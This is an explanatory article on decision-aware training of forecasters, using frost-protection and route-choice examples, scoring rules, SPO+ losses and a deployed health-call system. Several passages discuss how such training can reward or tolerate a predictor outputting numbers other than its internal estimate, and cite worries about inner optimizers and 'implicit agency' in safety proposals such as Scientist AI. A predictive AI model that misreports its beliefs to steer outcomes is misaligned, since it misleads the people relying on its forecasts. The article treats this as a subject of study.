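# Whether decision-aware training turns a predictor into an implicit policy

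## What it means to train a forecaster for accuracy or for decisions

A predictor, or forecaster, is a system that outputs a number or a probability distribution for something unknown, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, the travel time on a road or the chance of rain. Its developers can train it to make forecasts that match what happened more closely, or to make forecasts that lead to better results when people act on them. The second method is called decision-aware training or decision-focused learning, among other names. It is popular in logistics and energy management, where people make forecasts in order to decide what to do. It also raises the question of whether the trained system still estimates what is likely or outputs whatever number leads to good results.

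### A farmer and a frost

A farmer has a crop that frost can ruin. Each evening the farmer can pay 2 to protect it for the night. Without protection, the farmer loses 10 if frost comes and nothing otherwise.

| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | 2 | 2 |
| Leave unprotected | 10 | 0 |

If the probability of frost is $p$, leaving the crop alone costs $10p$ on average and protecting it costs 2, so protecting is cheaper when $p$ exceeds 0.2.

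Fruit growers in the Yakima Valley of Washington State can't rely on a single frost threshold all season, because their crops' sensitivity changes between bud break, bloom and small fruit. Katz, Murphy and Winkler modelled these growers in 1982, and *Frost Forecasting and Monitoring*, a chapter of a manual from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, reports the results. Compared with relying on climate records alone, the official forecasts of the 1970s were worth 34 percent of the value of apple production, and perfect forecasts would have been worth 52 percent.

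Suppose that the farmer gets the probability from a predictor, which takes in the evening's temperature, humidity and cloud cover and outputs a number $q$. The farmer then applies a decision rule, meaning a fixed procedure that turns a forecast into an action: protect if $q$ is above 0.2, otherwise do nothing. A policy is a mapping from inputs to actions. The predictor alone is not a policy in this sense, because its output is a number and not an action. Join it to the farmer's rule, though, and weather readings go in at one end and "protect" or "don't" comes out at the other. Sadana, Chenreddy and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, make the same observation about the general case, where an optimization program usually takes the farmer's place. Since the forecast varies with the data, they write, the combination "also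 provides a policy". A policy that consists of a predictor and the decision rule acting on its output is an implicit policy. (Developers can also skip the forecast and train a system that goes straight from weather readings to actions. Nobody would mistake that for a forecaster.)

The frost case is simple for two reasons. Frost is an exogenous outcome, meaning that neither the forecast nor the farmer's action affects whether it occurs. And everyone finds out in the morning whether it froze, even when the farmer protected the crop.

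A forecaster's belief is its best estimate given the information it has, and its report is the number it outputs. A misreport is a report that differs from the belief. Meteorologists call this hedging, which Jolliffe (2008), in *The impenetrable hedge*, defines as any difference between a forecaster's judgement and the forecast. A forecaster that believes 0.3 and reports 0.3, when better instruments would have supported 0.05, is wrong but is not misreporting. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, similarly count a mistaken predictor as "honest" as long as no preference about the effects of an answer has shaped the answer.

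The distinction is easier to grasp for a human forecaster than for a neural network, whose output is often the only number we can see. Calling that output a misreport assumes that the network internally encodes a better estimate, which is possible in principle. Bengio and colleagues discuss how to extract such estimates from a model and acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem.

### Scoring the stated probability

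*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) describes forecasting as a game against nature. The forecaster reports a probability distribution, nature produces the outcome, and a formula called a scoring rule uses both to calculate the forecaster's penalty. The best-known scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome. If frost counts as 1 and no frost as 0, reporting a probability $q$ of frost gives a penalty of $(1-q)^2$ when frost comes and $q^2$ when it does not.

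Take a forecaster that believes the chance of frost is 0.3. If it reports 0.3, its expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If it reports 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.30. Exaggerating makes the score worse, and so does playing down the risk. For any belief $p$ and report $q$,

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the report. The second is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise.

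A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the standard definitions in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (they treat scores as rewards to maximize rather than losses to minimize, so their inequalities are reversed). The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and developers use it to train language models to predict text.

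A plausible score can still reward a forecaster for reporting something other than its belief. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome, rather than its square. A forecaster that gives frost a probability of 0.3 but reports $q$ would expect a penalty of $0.3(1-q) + 0.7q = 0.3 + 0.4q$, which is lowest at $q = 0$, so it would do best to report no chance of frost. Weather services often rescale a score against a reference forecast, such as the historical average, to show how much skill the forecaster added. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the rescaled score is generally not proper, even when the original score is, although for the Brier score the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

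The score takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a way to grade forecasters that would not tempt them into "playing the system", by which Brier meant forecasting something other than what they thought would happen. Brier scored ten actual forecasts of rain by adding up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so the original scale runs from 0 to 2, double the modern one. The forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42.

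Accuracy-only training means training a predictor with a strictly proper scoring rule, so that the loss depends only on the forecast and the observed outcome, not on what the farmer did that night or what that cost.

### Charging the forecaster for the farmer's losses

Decision-aware training puts the farmer's bill into the loss, either alone or as one ingredient. The decision loss is the realized cost of the action that the forecast led to. If $q$ is above 0.2, the farmer protects the crop and the forecaster's penalty is 2. If $q$ is 0.2 or less, the penalty is 10 on a frosty night and 0 on a mild one. Over $N$ past nights, with $y_i$ for the outcome, $a(q_i)$ for the farmer's action and $c$ for the costs in the table, the two quantities to minimize are

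$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (y_i - q_i)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c\big(a(q_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) subtracts from each night's cost the least the farmer could have paid with perfect foresight. An unprotected crop on a frosty night then counts as 8 instead of 10. In the frost example, the amount subtracted depends only on the weather, so it doesn't affect how the forecasts rank.

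The two losses can rank forecasts differently. Here are three possible reports from a forecaster whose belief is 0.3, with averages taken over that belief:

| Report | Expected Brier score | Farmer's action | Farmer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | Leaves unprotected | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | Protects | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | Protects | 2 |

A report of 0.1 gets a better Brier score than a report of 0.6, but it is worse for the farmer because it falls on the wrong side of the 0.2 threshold.

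Liu gives an example with a fitted model in place of a single number. A driver chooses between a road with a fixed cost of 1 and a road whose cost depends on conditions $x$, such as the weather. An ordinary least-squares line fits the cost data well but puts the switch between roads at $x = 4$, when it should be near $x = 1$. A second line fits the data badly over most of the range but puts the switch in the right place, so its choices are nearly optimal. The example depends on a straight line being too simple to follow the true curve everywhere. Some error is unavoidable, and training on the decision loss puts it where it does little harm. Liu notes that when the model is flexible enough to represent the true relationship, it can learn more slowly from decision training than from ordinary training, because the decision loss discards much of the information in the data.

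Like several other works, *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) motivates the method by arguing that small errors close to a threshold "can flip the chosen action" and prove expensive. The frost case only partly supports this. If the true chance of frost is 0.21 and the report is 0.19, the farmer leaves the crop unprotected and, if frost comes, loses 10 instead of paying 2. Averaged over many such nights, however, the error costs 0.1 a night, because the two actions are nearly equally good close to the threshold.

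Developers can train a forecaster on both prediction error and the quality of the resulting decisions. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) describes the standard options of training on either one alone, then combines both with a third term for fairness. Training on such a combination still counts as decision-aware.

In meteorology, *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes a forecast's consistency (its match with the forecaster's judgement), quality (its match with the weather) and value (its benefit to users). Accuracy-only training rewards quality, and decision-aware training rewards value. Neither measures consistency directly, because the training data don't record what the forecaster believed. A strictly proper score rewards consistency indirectly, by giving the honest report the best expected score. It is less obvious whether scoring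 forecasts by the farmer's bill does the same, though Dawid and Musio show that when a user always acts optimally on the forecast, the resulting score is at least proper.

### What training does to a network

The forecasters at the Weather Bureau could look at their scores and change their own habits, whereas a neural network is changed by a training program. A network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which *Deep learning*, a 2015 review by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, compares to knobs. The program runs the network on an example and computes the loss. It then works out, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger. This list of slopes is the gradient. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

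Suppose the network outputs 0.5 on a clear, cold evening and no frost follows. The Brier score is 0.25, and a lower output would have scored better, so the program adjusts the weights to lower the output on such evenings. After a frosty night, it adjusts them to raise the output. If frost follows 30 percent of these evenings, the upward and downward adjustments balance when the output is 0.3. The farmer's bill is harder to train on because outputs of 0.5 and 0.51 lead to the same action and the same cost, so the bill gives no direction for adjusting the weights. Developers have several ways around this. In either case, saying that training "rewards" an output means only that training tends to move the weights towards producing it.

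### Three things "it has become a policy" can mean

Someone who claims that decision-aware training has turned a predictor into a policy may have any of these in mind:

1. The predictor and the decision rule together are formally a policy.
2. Training rewards misreports. In some situations a number other than the forecaster's best estimate has a lower expected loss.
3. The network itself pursues outcomes. It contains what researchers call an inner optimizer, a process that searches for outputs that will achieve some goal.

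A predictor and a decision rule can form a policy even when training doesn't reward misreporting. If the frost predictor is trained only on the Brier score and the farmer acts on its forecasts, the two together map weather readings to actions, although honest reporting still gives the best expected score in training. A printed table of historical frost frequencies could replace the predictor, and the combination would still be a policy.

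Training can also reward misreports without producing a network that pursues a goal. Suppose a farmer distrusts forecasts and protects the crop only when the report is above 0.5. On a night with a 0.3 chance of frost, the honest report leaves the crop unprotected, at an expected cost of 3, while any report above 0.5 lowers the expected cost to 2. Training to minimize this farmer's costs therefore favors exaggeration. (The 0.6 in the earlier table cost the farmer the same as the honest report, so training did not favor it.) Yet the predictor might be a formula with three coefficients that contains no model of the farmer and carries out no search, and training might only give it a larger constant term.

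Never rewarding a predictor for the effects of its forecasts also does not settle what happens inside the network. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that an inner optimizer could still emerge. They argue that a dangerous one would be very improbable under their assumptions, but they do not claim that it would be impossible.

The distinctions matter because some proposals for safe AI rely on a system that only predicts. One is Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues are developing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced it as a system limited to computing probabilistic answers, and *AI Safety* (2026) presents it as a way of "separating prediction from outcome-seeking agency". Bengio and colleagues warn that training on downstream outcomes risks creating "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behavior that the designers never specified. Their predictor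 would also serve as a guardrail that blocks an action when the predicted probability of harm exceeds a limit. Like the farmer's decision rule, this guardrail compares a single reported number with a threshold.

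## How decision results reach a forecaster's parameters

To train a forecaster on decision results, a program has to trace the loss from an action back to the forecast behind it. In many decision problems, it can trace the loss to the action but not from the action to the forecast. Much of the technical work on decision-focused learning addresses this problem.

### One pass through the loop

A delivery driver has two roads to a depot. On one recorded morning, road A took 20 minutes and road B took 30. Decision-aware training on that record goes like this:

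1. The network takes in what the driver could have known before setting out, such as the hour, the weather and the traffic.
2. It outputs a forecast, say 26 minutes for A and 24 for B.
3. A solver, which is a program that finds the cheapest permitted action for a given set of costs, treats the forecast as the truth and picks B.
4. The training program looks up how long B really took and charges the network 30 minutes.
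5. It calculates the gradient of that charge and adjusts the weights to lower it.

The program uses the record of a past morning to calculate how long the solver's chosen route would have taken. It can do this without anyone driving because the record includes the travel times for both routes.

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, gave the loop its best-known loss, the SPO loss (the initials stand for "smart predict-then-optimize"). Write $c$ for the true costs, $\hat c$ for the forecast and $w^*(\cdot)$ for the action that the solver picks when it is given those costs. Then

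$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c),$$

which is the decision loss minus the cost of the best action in hindsight. For the driver it is 30 − 20 = 10 minutes.

This loss depends on the forecast only through the action chosen. Doubling both forecasts changes nothing, because the solver still picks the same road. A forecast of zero minutes for every road makes all the roads tie. If ties went in the forecaster's favor, that forecast would always get a perfect score. Elmachtoub and Grigas prevent this by assuming that ties break in the worst possible way.

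### Why the loss has no slope

The driver's loss is flat for the same reason as the farmer's bill. It stays at 10 while the network lowers its forecast for A from 26 towards 24, because the solver still picks B. Just below 24, the solver switches to A and the loss drops straight to 0. The slope is therefore zero on both sides of the switch and undefined at the switch, so step 5 has no usable gradient.

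Every linear program has this problem. A linear program, such as finding a shortest route, minimizes a total cost that is a weighted sum of the amounts chosen, subject to linear constraints. The permitted actions form a shape with flat sides, and the solver returns one of its corners. Liu explains that each corner is the lowest-cost choice for a whole cone of cost forecasts. The loss is therefore constant inside a cone and can jump at the boundary. Averaging the loss over uncertain travel times leaves it just as flat, because the action depends only on the forecast.

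### Differentiating through the solver

One remedy is to soften the decision until it moves smoothly with the forecast. At the cheapest action, costs and constraints balance in a way that a set of equations describes, called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. If the forecast changes slightly, the action has to change so that the equations still hold, and the implicit function theorem from calculus gives the rate. For a plain linear program that rate is zero, so developers first add a penalty $R$ that pulls the action away from the corners:

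$$\tilde w(\hat c) = \arg\min_{w}\ \hat c^\top w + \alpha R(w).$$

With one common penalty, the driver takes road A with probability $1/(1+e^{(\hat c_A-\hat c_B)/\alpha})$. At $\alpha = 2$ and the forecast above, that is 27 percent, and the expected trip takes 27.3 minutes. Lowering the forecast for A by a minute shortens the expected trip by about one minute, so the gradient can now update the weights. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the softened driver behaves almost exactly like the real one, taking A about once in 22,000 trips, and the slope is again close to zero.

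In *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2025) manage this trade-off when costs arrive one round at a time and may drift. Earlier theory had assumed a fixed batch of data. In each round, the network makes a forecast, the solver acts on it, the true costs become known, and the program updates the network's weights.

### Replacing the loss: SPO+

Another remedy keeps the solver as it is and trains on a different loss, one that has a slope and never falls below the true one. Elmachtoub and Grigas derived the standard example, SPO+:

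$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c, c) = \max_{w\in S}\,(c-2\hat c)^\top w \;+\; 2\hat c^\top w^*(c) \;-\; c^\top w^*(c),$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted actions. They start from the SPO loss and loosen it in steps, each of which can only raise the value. The main ones are to let the maximum range over all permitted actions instead of only those that are optimal for the forecast, and to substitute the truly best action for the forecast's favorite in the middle term.

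For the driver's morning the formula reduces to

$$\max\big(0,\; 10 + 2(\hat c_A - \hat c_B)\big),$$

which is 14 for the forecast of 26 and 24. Its slope tells the program to lower the forecast for A and raise the one for B. The loss reaches zero once the forecast puts A at least 5 minutes ahead, although the real gap was 10. Forecasts of 100 and 105 minutes would do as well as 20 and 25.

SPO+ is convex in the forecast, so it has no local minima worse than the global one, though a deep network can introduce some. Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that minimizing SPO+ also minimizes the SPO loss when the distribution of costs is fully known, continuous and symmetric around its mean. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) bounds how far the SPO loss can be from its minimum when SPO+ is close to its own. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*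 (2026) still uses SPO+ because the original loss is too hard to minimize directly.

In Elmachtoub and Grigas's experiments on shortest paths and investment portfolios, the advantage of their method generally grew as the forecasting model became less able to fit the truth. They explain that the method makes "'better' wrong predictions", in effect "tricking" the solver into near-optimal choices. In one of their illustrations, which resembles Liu's two roads, the fitted lines look nothing like the data but lead to the right choice of road every time. Any pair of lines that crossed in the right narrow interval would give the same result.

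### Adding noise and keeping what works

The third approach needs no formula for the solver at all. The network outputs the center of a probability distribution, the program draws a forecast from it, the solver acts on that forecast, and the program notes the cost $C$. It then uses the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[C] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,C\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat c \mid x)\,\big],$$

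where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta(\hat c\mid x)$ for the probability of drawing forecast $\hat c$ on input $x$. Following this gradient makes forecasts that led to low costs more likely and forecasts that led to high costs less likely. It is the policy-gradient method of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, and the forecast takes the place of the action. *Score Function Gradient Estimation to Widen the Applicability of Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) applies it to forecasters. The estimates are noisy, because each one depends on a few random draws and the cost still jumps.

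A related method adds random noise to the forecast many times and averages the solver's answers. If the noise in the difference between the two roads' forecasts has a standard deviation of 4 minutes, the driver's solver picks A on 31 percent of the draws, and that percentage rises smoothly as the forecast for A falls.

Repeatedly solving the decision problem during training takes a lot of computation. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* reduces this computation by solving the full problem only occasionally and reusing information from the last solution in between.

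### A deployed example

The Indian charity ARMMAN sends automated health messages to the phones of pregnant women and new mothers, but many stop listening. Health workers can phone them, but only a few hundred a week out of thousands. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that has chosen whom to call since 2022.

For each mother, a network takes in registration details such as age, education and language, and outputs four probabilities: the chance that she will listen next week, with and without a call, if she is listening now and if she isn't. A fixed procedure converts these into a priority score called the Whittle index, the smallest bonus for *not* calling her that would leave a planner indifferent. The mothers with the highest scores get the calls. Training follows the chain rule through every stage,

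$$\frac{dV}{d\theta} = \frac{dV}{d\pi}\cdot\frac{d\pi}{dI}\cdot\frac{dI}{dP}\cdot\frac{dP}{d\theta},$$

from an estimate $V$ of total listening, to the calling policy $\pi$, to the index $I$, to the predicted probabilities $P$, to the weights.

A randomized trial split 9,000 mothers equally between no calls, calls chosen by an accuracy-trained network and calls chosen by a decision-trained network. Each calling group received 300 calls a week for six weeks. Compared with no calls, the accuracy-trained network's calls cut the cumulative loss of listeners by 10 percent and the decision-trained network's by 31 percent. The two networks were of the same type and used the same calling rule, so the training objective probably explains the difference. In the earlier experiments of *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), decision-trained networks led to better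 decisions even though accuracy-trained networks had the smallest prediction error.

### Searching over forecasters is searching over policies

Call the forecaster $f$ and the solver $a^*$. The action on input $x$ is $a^*(f(x))$, so each forecaster defines a policy $\pi_f(x) = a^*(f(x))$. Let $\mathcal F$ be the family of forecasters that the network can represent and $\Pi_{\mathcal F}$ the set of policies they define. Then, by substitution,

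$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_i c\big(a^*(f(x_i)),\,y_i\big) \;=\; \min_{\pi\in\Pi_{\mathcal F}}\ \frac1n\sum_i c\big(\pi(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The left side is decision-aware training, and the right side is policy optimization, a search for the policy with the lowest average cost. *Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (Hu, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem as policy optimization from the start.

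$\Pi_{\mathcal F}$ is smaller than the set of all policies because the solver never returns a forbidden action and the forecasters may be too simple to produce every pattern of choices. If each road's forecast is linear in the amount of rain, for example, the driver can switch roads at most once as the rain gets heavier. Many forecasters also produce the same policy, so finding the best policy does not fully determine the forecasts.

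Some developers abandon forecasting altogether. In *Combinatorial Optimization Augmented Machine Learning*, Schiffer, Hoppe and colleagues (2026) survey systems in which a network feeds numbers to a solver. They note that these numbers need not represent expected demands or costs, and call them latent "knobs" that the network adjusts to get a low-cost solution. The winning entry in a 2022 vehicle-routing competition worked this way. Its network assigned each delivery request a "prize", and a solver weighed the prizes against driving costs to choose which requests to serve now. The real problem had no prizes, so there were no true values against which to check the network's numbers.

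In *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Decision-Making*, Hoppe, Baty and colleagues (2025) explicitly treat a scoring network and its solver as a policy, which they train with an actor-critic method. The scoring network and solver form the actor, which chooses actions, while a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. To update the actor, they add noise to the scores, run the solver on each noisy version to get candidate actions, and rate these with the critic. They then average the candidates, giving more weight to the better-rated ones, and adjust the scoring network so that the solver's output moves towards that average.

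Hoppe and colleagues compared this with two other ways of training the same scoring network and solver: imitating an expert's decisions, and PPO, a widely used general reinforcement-learning algorithm. On three one-shot problems their method matched imitation without needing an expert, and it beat PPO by up to 54 percent. On three problems with a sequence of decisions the results were:

| Simulated problem | Gain over imitation | Gain over PPO |
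|---|---|---|
| Scheduling vehicles as requests arrive | About equal | 16% |
| Choosing which products to offer | 8% | 77% |
| Finding a path to a moving target | 78% | 92% |

Training took about half an hour per problem, compared with 3 to 12 minutes for the alternatives, mainly because each update required up to 61 solver runs.

A travel-time forecaster that feeds a route solver has the same role in the system as this scoring network, and the same algorithm could train it. But its predicted travel times, unlike prizes, can be wrong.

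### Two paths from report to cost

So far the driver's choice of road has had no effect on how long either road takes. When actions do change outcomes, a report can affect the cost in two ways. Let $q$ be the report, $a$ the action, $y$ the outcome and $c(a,y)$ the cost, and suppose that everything is smooth enough to differentiate. Then

$$\frac{dc}{d\theta} = \Big(\underbrace{\frac{\partial c}{\partial a}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial c}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{da}}_{\text{through the outcome}}\Big)\cdot\frac{da}{dq}\cdot\frac{dq}{d\theta}.$$

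The direct term measures how the report affects cost through the action, with the outcome held fixed. The outcome term measures the further effect on cost that arises because the action changes the outcome.

Imagine a navigation service that guides a whole town's traffic. Road B always takes 30 minutes. Road A takes 20 when empty and $20+20s$ when a share $s$ of the cars use it. The average trip takes $30 - 10s + 20s^2$ minutes, and its derivative splits into

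$$(-10+20s) \;+\; 20s.$$

The part in brackets is the direct term, the current difference in travel time between the two roads. The remaining $20s$ is the extra delay that new cars on A cause for the cars already there. Training on the direct term alone sends cars to A until both roads take 30 minutes, at $s=0.5$, which is no faster than if road A didn't exist. Training on both terms stops at $s=0.25$, where the average is 28.75 minutes. But if drivers simply take whichever road looks faster, the service can't maintain that split with accurate forecasts, because A would take 25 minutes and the other road 30, and anyone who believed the forecasts would take A.

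*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) makes the same split for performative prediction, where deploying a model changes the data it is meant to predict. Ordinary retraining on fresh data uses only the direct term in each round. In one of the paper's examples, this retraining converges to a parameter value twice as large as the best one.

In the driver's loop, the outcome term is exactly zero. The travel times are already recorded and stay the same whichever road the solver picks in the replay, so $dy/da = 0$. The calculation would give zero even if the service's own past advice had caused the recorded jams.

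The outcome term comes back when the training signal includes the action's effect on the world. That happens if developers train on live results, let a reinforcement-learning system keep learning after deployment, or use a simulator that responds to actions. In Hoppe and colleagues' simulated product-assortment problem, for example, past offers change how attractive the items are later.

A program can also calculate the outcome term from old data if it uses them to estimate what other actions would have led to. The phone-call system does this. Its reward counts only whether mothers listen, so a call can raise the reward only by changing what a mother does. The direct term is therefore zero, and the whole training signal comes through the outcome. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) also assumes a model of how the data will shift, calculates both terms separately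 and adds them. Without such a model, developers can see the shifted data only after deployment, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out.

### Costs that the record does not show

Even when actions don't change outcomes, the record may not show how other actions would have turned out. The farmer always learns whether it froze and so can work out what either choice would have cost, which is called full feedback. A driver who takes road A usually doesn't find out how long road B would have taken, even though the choice had no effect on B. Hu and colleagues call this bandit feedback, after the gambler who sees the payout of only the slot machine he played. Their example is trip data of the kind Uber has published, which give the total time of each ride but not the time on every street in the city.

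With bandit feedback, the program can't look up the charge in step 4 and must estimate it. Hu and colleagues adapt three methods. The first fits a model of the missing costs and uses its output. The second reweights the record, so that if past drivers took B on only one morning in five, each of those trips counts five times. The third combines the two. All three assume that past choices did not depend on hidden factors that also affected the costs, and that past drivers tried enough different routes. No method can recover the cost of a road that nobody took and that shares nothing with the others.

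When actions also change outcomes, the gap is harder to fill. A shop that charged 5 and sold 40 items has no record of what it would have sold at 6. Cristian, Harsha and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making*, train a model $f(x,v)$ that predicts demand at price $v$ by minimizing

$$\sum_n \big(c(v_n, f(x_n,v_n)) - c(v_n, z_n)\big)^2,$$

where $v_n$ is a price that the shop really charged and $z_n$ the demand that followed. The forecast is right, for this purpose, when it implies the revenue that the shop actually earned. This loss uses the decision problem to determine which errors matter, but nothing in it rewards high revenue. The optimizing happens afterwards, when the shop looks for the best price. In their pricing and assortment experiments, this still gave better decisions than training on demand alone.

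### An accuracy-trained forecaster is half of a policy too

A predictor and its decision rule together form a policy by construction, as in the frost example. Hu and colleagues' definition of $\pi_f$ likewise does not refer to training, so it covers a forecaster fitted by least squares as well as one trained on SPO+.

When a model is flexible enough to represent the true relationship, training it for accuracy can give a better policy than training it on decisions, because decision training can need more data to perform as well. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (2020) proves that the difference in data needed can be large.

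Accuracy-based training selects a forecaster's weights by how closely its forecasts match the record, while decision-aware training selects them by how little loss the resulting actions incur. The system's structure doesn't show which standard training followed. If both kinds of training arrived at the same weights, they would produce the same policy, and no test of its behavior could reveal which kind was used.

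## When a decision loss rewards the truth and when it only tolerates error

Accuracy training and decision training can be expected to produce the same forecasts only if their losses favor the same ones. For a farmer who acts sensibly on a frost forecast, the two losses never conflict, because no false forecast has a lower expected cost than the true one. But many false forecasts have the same expected cost as the true one, so decision training does not move the network away from them.

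### Why no report beats an honest one

Let $p$ be the forecaster's belief about frost, and write $C_p(a)$ for the expected cost of action $a$ when the chance of frost is $p$. A farmer who trusts a report $q$ takes the action $a(q)$ that makes $C_q$ as low as possible. The forecaster therefore expects a decision loss of $C_p(a(q))$. By definition, $a(p)$ is the cheapest of all the actions when the probability is $p$, and $a(q)$ is one of those actions. So

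$$C_p(a(p)) \le C_p(a(q)) \quad \text{for every report } q,$$

which is what makes a score proper. Dawid and Musio give this proof for virtually any decision problem, however many actions and outcomes it has. If two actions tie, the user can pick either.

The same $p$ appears on both sides, so the proof holds only if neither the forecast nor the action affects the outcome. The user must also take the best action for the forecast, unlike the distrustful farmer, who waits for a report above 0.5 before acting.

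When both conditions hold, a forecaster can't help the farmer by misstating the risk of frost. The farmer's threshold of 0.2 already reflects that a ruined crop costs five times as much as protection, so an exaggerated forecast would count those costs twice.

### Why a false report can do equally well

When the chance of frost is 0.3, a report of 0.9 costs the farmer 2, the same as the honest report, while a report of 0.1 has an expected cost of 3. The decision loss is therefore proper but not strictly proper. The Brier score penalizes a report of 0.9 more than the honest one, with an expected penalty of 0.57 against 0.21.

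On such evenings, the loss does not push the network's output from 0.9 towards 0.3 or from 0.3 towards 0.9. The final output depends on the starting weights, on the other evenings the network is trained on, and on how the developers gave the loss a gradient. If the network internally encoded 0.3 but output 0.9, that would be a misreport that training tolerated but never rewarded.

A forecasting error that is harmless to one user can still hurt another. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe a forecaster that gives a 40 percent chance of rain on half of all days and 60 percent on the rest, when the real frequencies are 20 and 80 percent. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50 percent loses nothing, because the corrected forecasts would lead to the same choices. Suppose frost forecasts had the same flaw and protection cost the farmer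 3 instead of 2. The farmer would pay 3 for protection on nights with a 40 percent forecast, when leaving the crop unprotected would cost only 2 on average.

Forecasts must be calibrated to be safe for every user, meaning that frost occurs after 40 percent of the forecasts that give it a 40 percent chance, and likewise for every other forecast probability. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that a forecasting procedure is calibrated in the long run exactly when no user with bounded payoffs could have done better by systematically reinterpreting its forecasts.

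### Every proper score is someone's bill

Conversely, every proper score is the decision loss of some problem. For any proper score $S(q,y)$, we can construct a problem in which the user chooses a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and incurs the loss $S(a,y)$. Because the score is proper, a user who believes the forecast $q$ minimizes expected loss by choosing $a=q$. The user's loss is then $S(q,y)$, the original score. Foster and Hart likewise treat bounded payoffs and bounded proper scores as equivalent.

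That user is rather contrived, but for the Brier score a whole region of farmers will do just as well. Suppose that each farmer loses 10 to an unprotected frost, and that the price $k$ of protection varies evenly from 0 to 10 across the region. Everyone with $k$ below $10q$ protects. With $y=1$ for frost and $y=0$ for none, the average bill is

$$\frac{1}{10}\int_0^{10q} k\,dk \;+\; 10y(1-q) \;=\; 5\big[(y-q)^2 + y\big].$$

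Apart from the factor of 5 and a term that depends only on the weather, this is the Brier score. A developer who trained a forecaster on the region's average frost bill would be training it for accuracy alone without knowing it. Hu and Wu use a general version of this idea, in which any bounded yes-or-no decision problem is a weighted mixture of single-threshold problems.

A graph of the user's lowest expected cost shows why some of these scores are strict and others are not. Let $H(p)$ be that cost when the probability is $p$. For the original farmer, $H(p)$ is the smaller of $10p$ and 2, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at 0.2. For the Brier score, $H(p)$ is $p(1-p)$, which curves everywhere. Foster and Hart give the standard result that the expected cost of reporting $q$ when the truth is $p$ equals the height, at $p$, of the line that touches the graph at $q$. Along a straight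 stretch, every report has the same line and therefore the same expected cost. If the graph curves everywhere, each report has its own line, and only the honest report's line touches the graph at $p$, so any other report has a higher expected cost.

When the user optimizes and the action doesn't change the outcome, accuracy training and decision training aren't sharply distinct. Both losses depend only on the forecast and the outcome, because the forecast determines the action. One farmer's costs put all the weight on the threshold at 0.2, while the Brier score weights every threshold equally. Whether training rewards honest forecasts depends less on whether the loss includes someone's costs than on how the user acts and whether the action changes the outcome.

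### Adding an accuracy score as an anchor

Developers can have some of both. Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, work with forecasters that output a set of samples, such as ten possible wind speeds, instead of one number. Developers often train these on the energy score, which for a single quantity is

$$\mathrm{ES} = \mathbb{E}|Y-y| \;-\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|,$$

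where $y$ is the outcome and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The first part favors samples close to the outcome. The second favors spread, so that the samples don't all bunch together. The energy score is strictly proper, and Raeth and Ludwig mix it with the decision loss $S_c$:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-w)\,\mathrm{ES} + w\,S_c, \qquad 0 \le w < 1.$$

The mixture is also strictly proper. Any false forecast has a worse expected energy score than the truth and an expected decision loss that is no better, so its weighted sum is worse.

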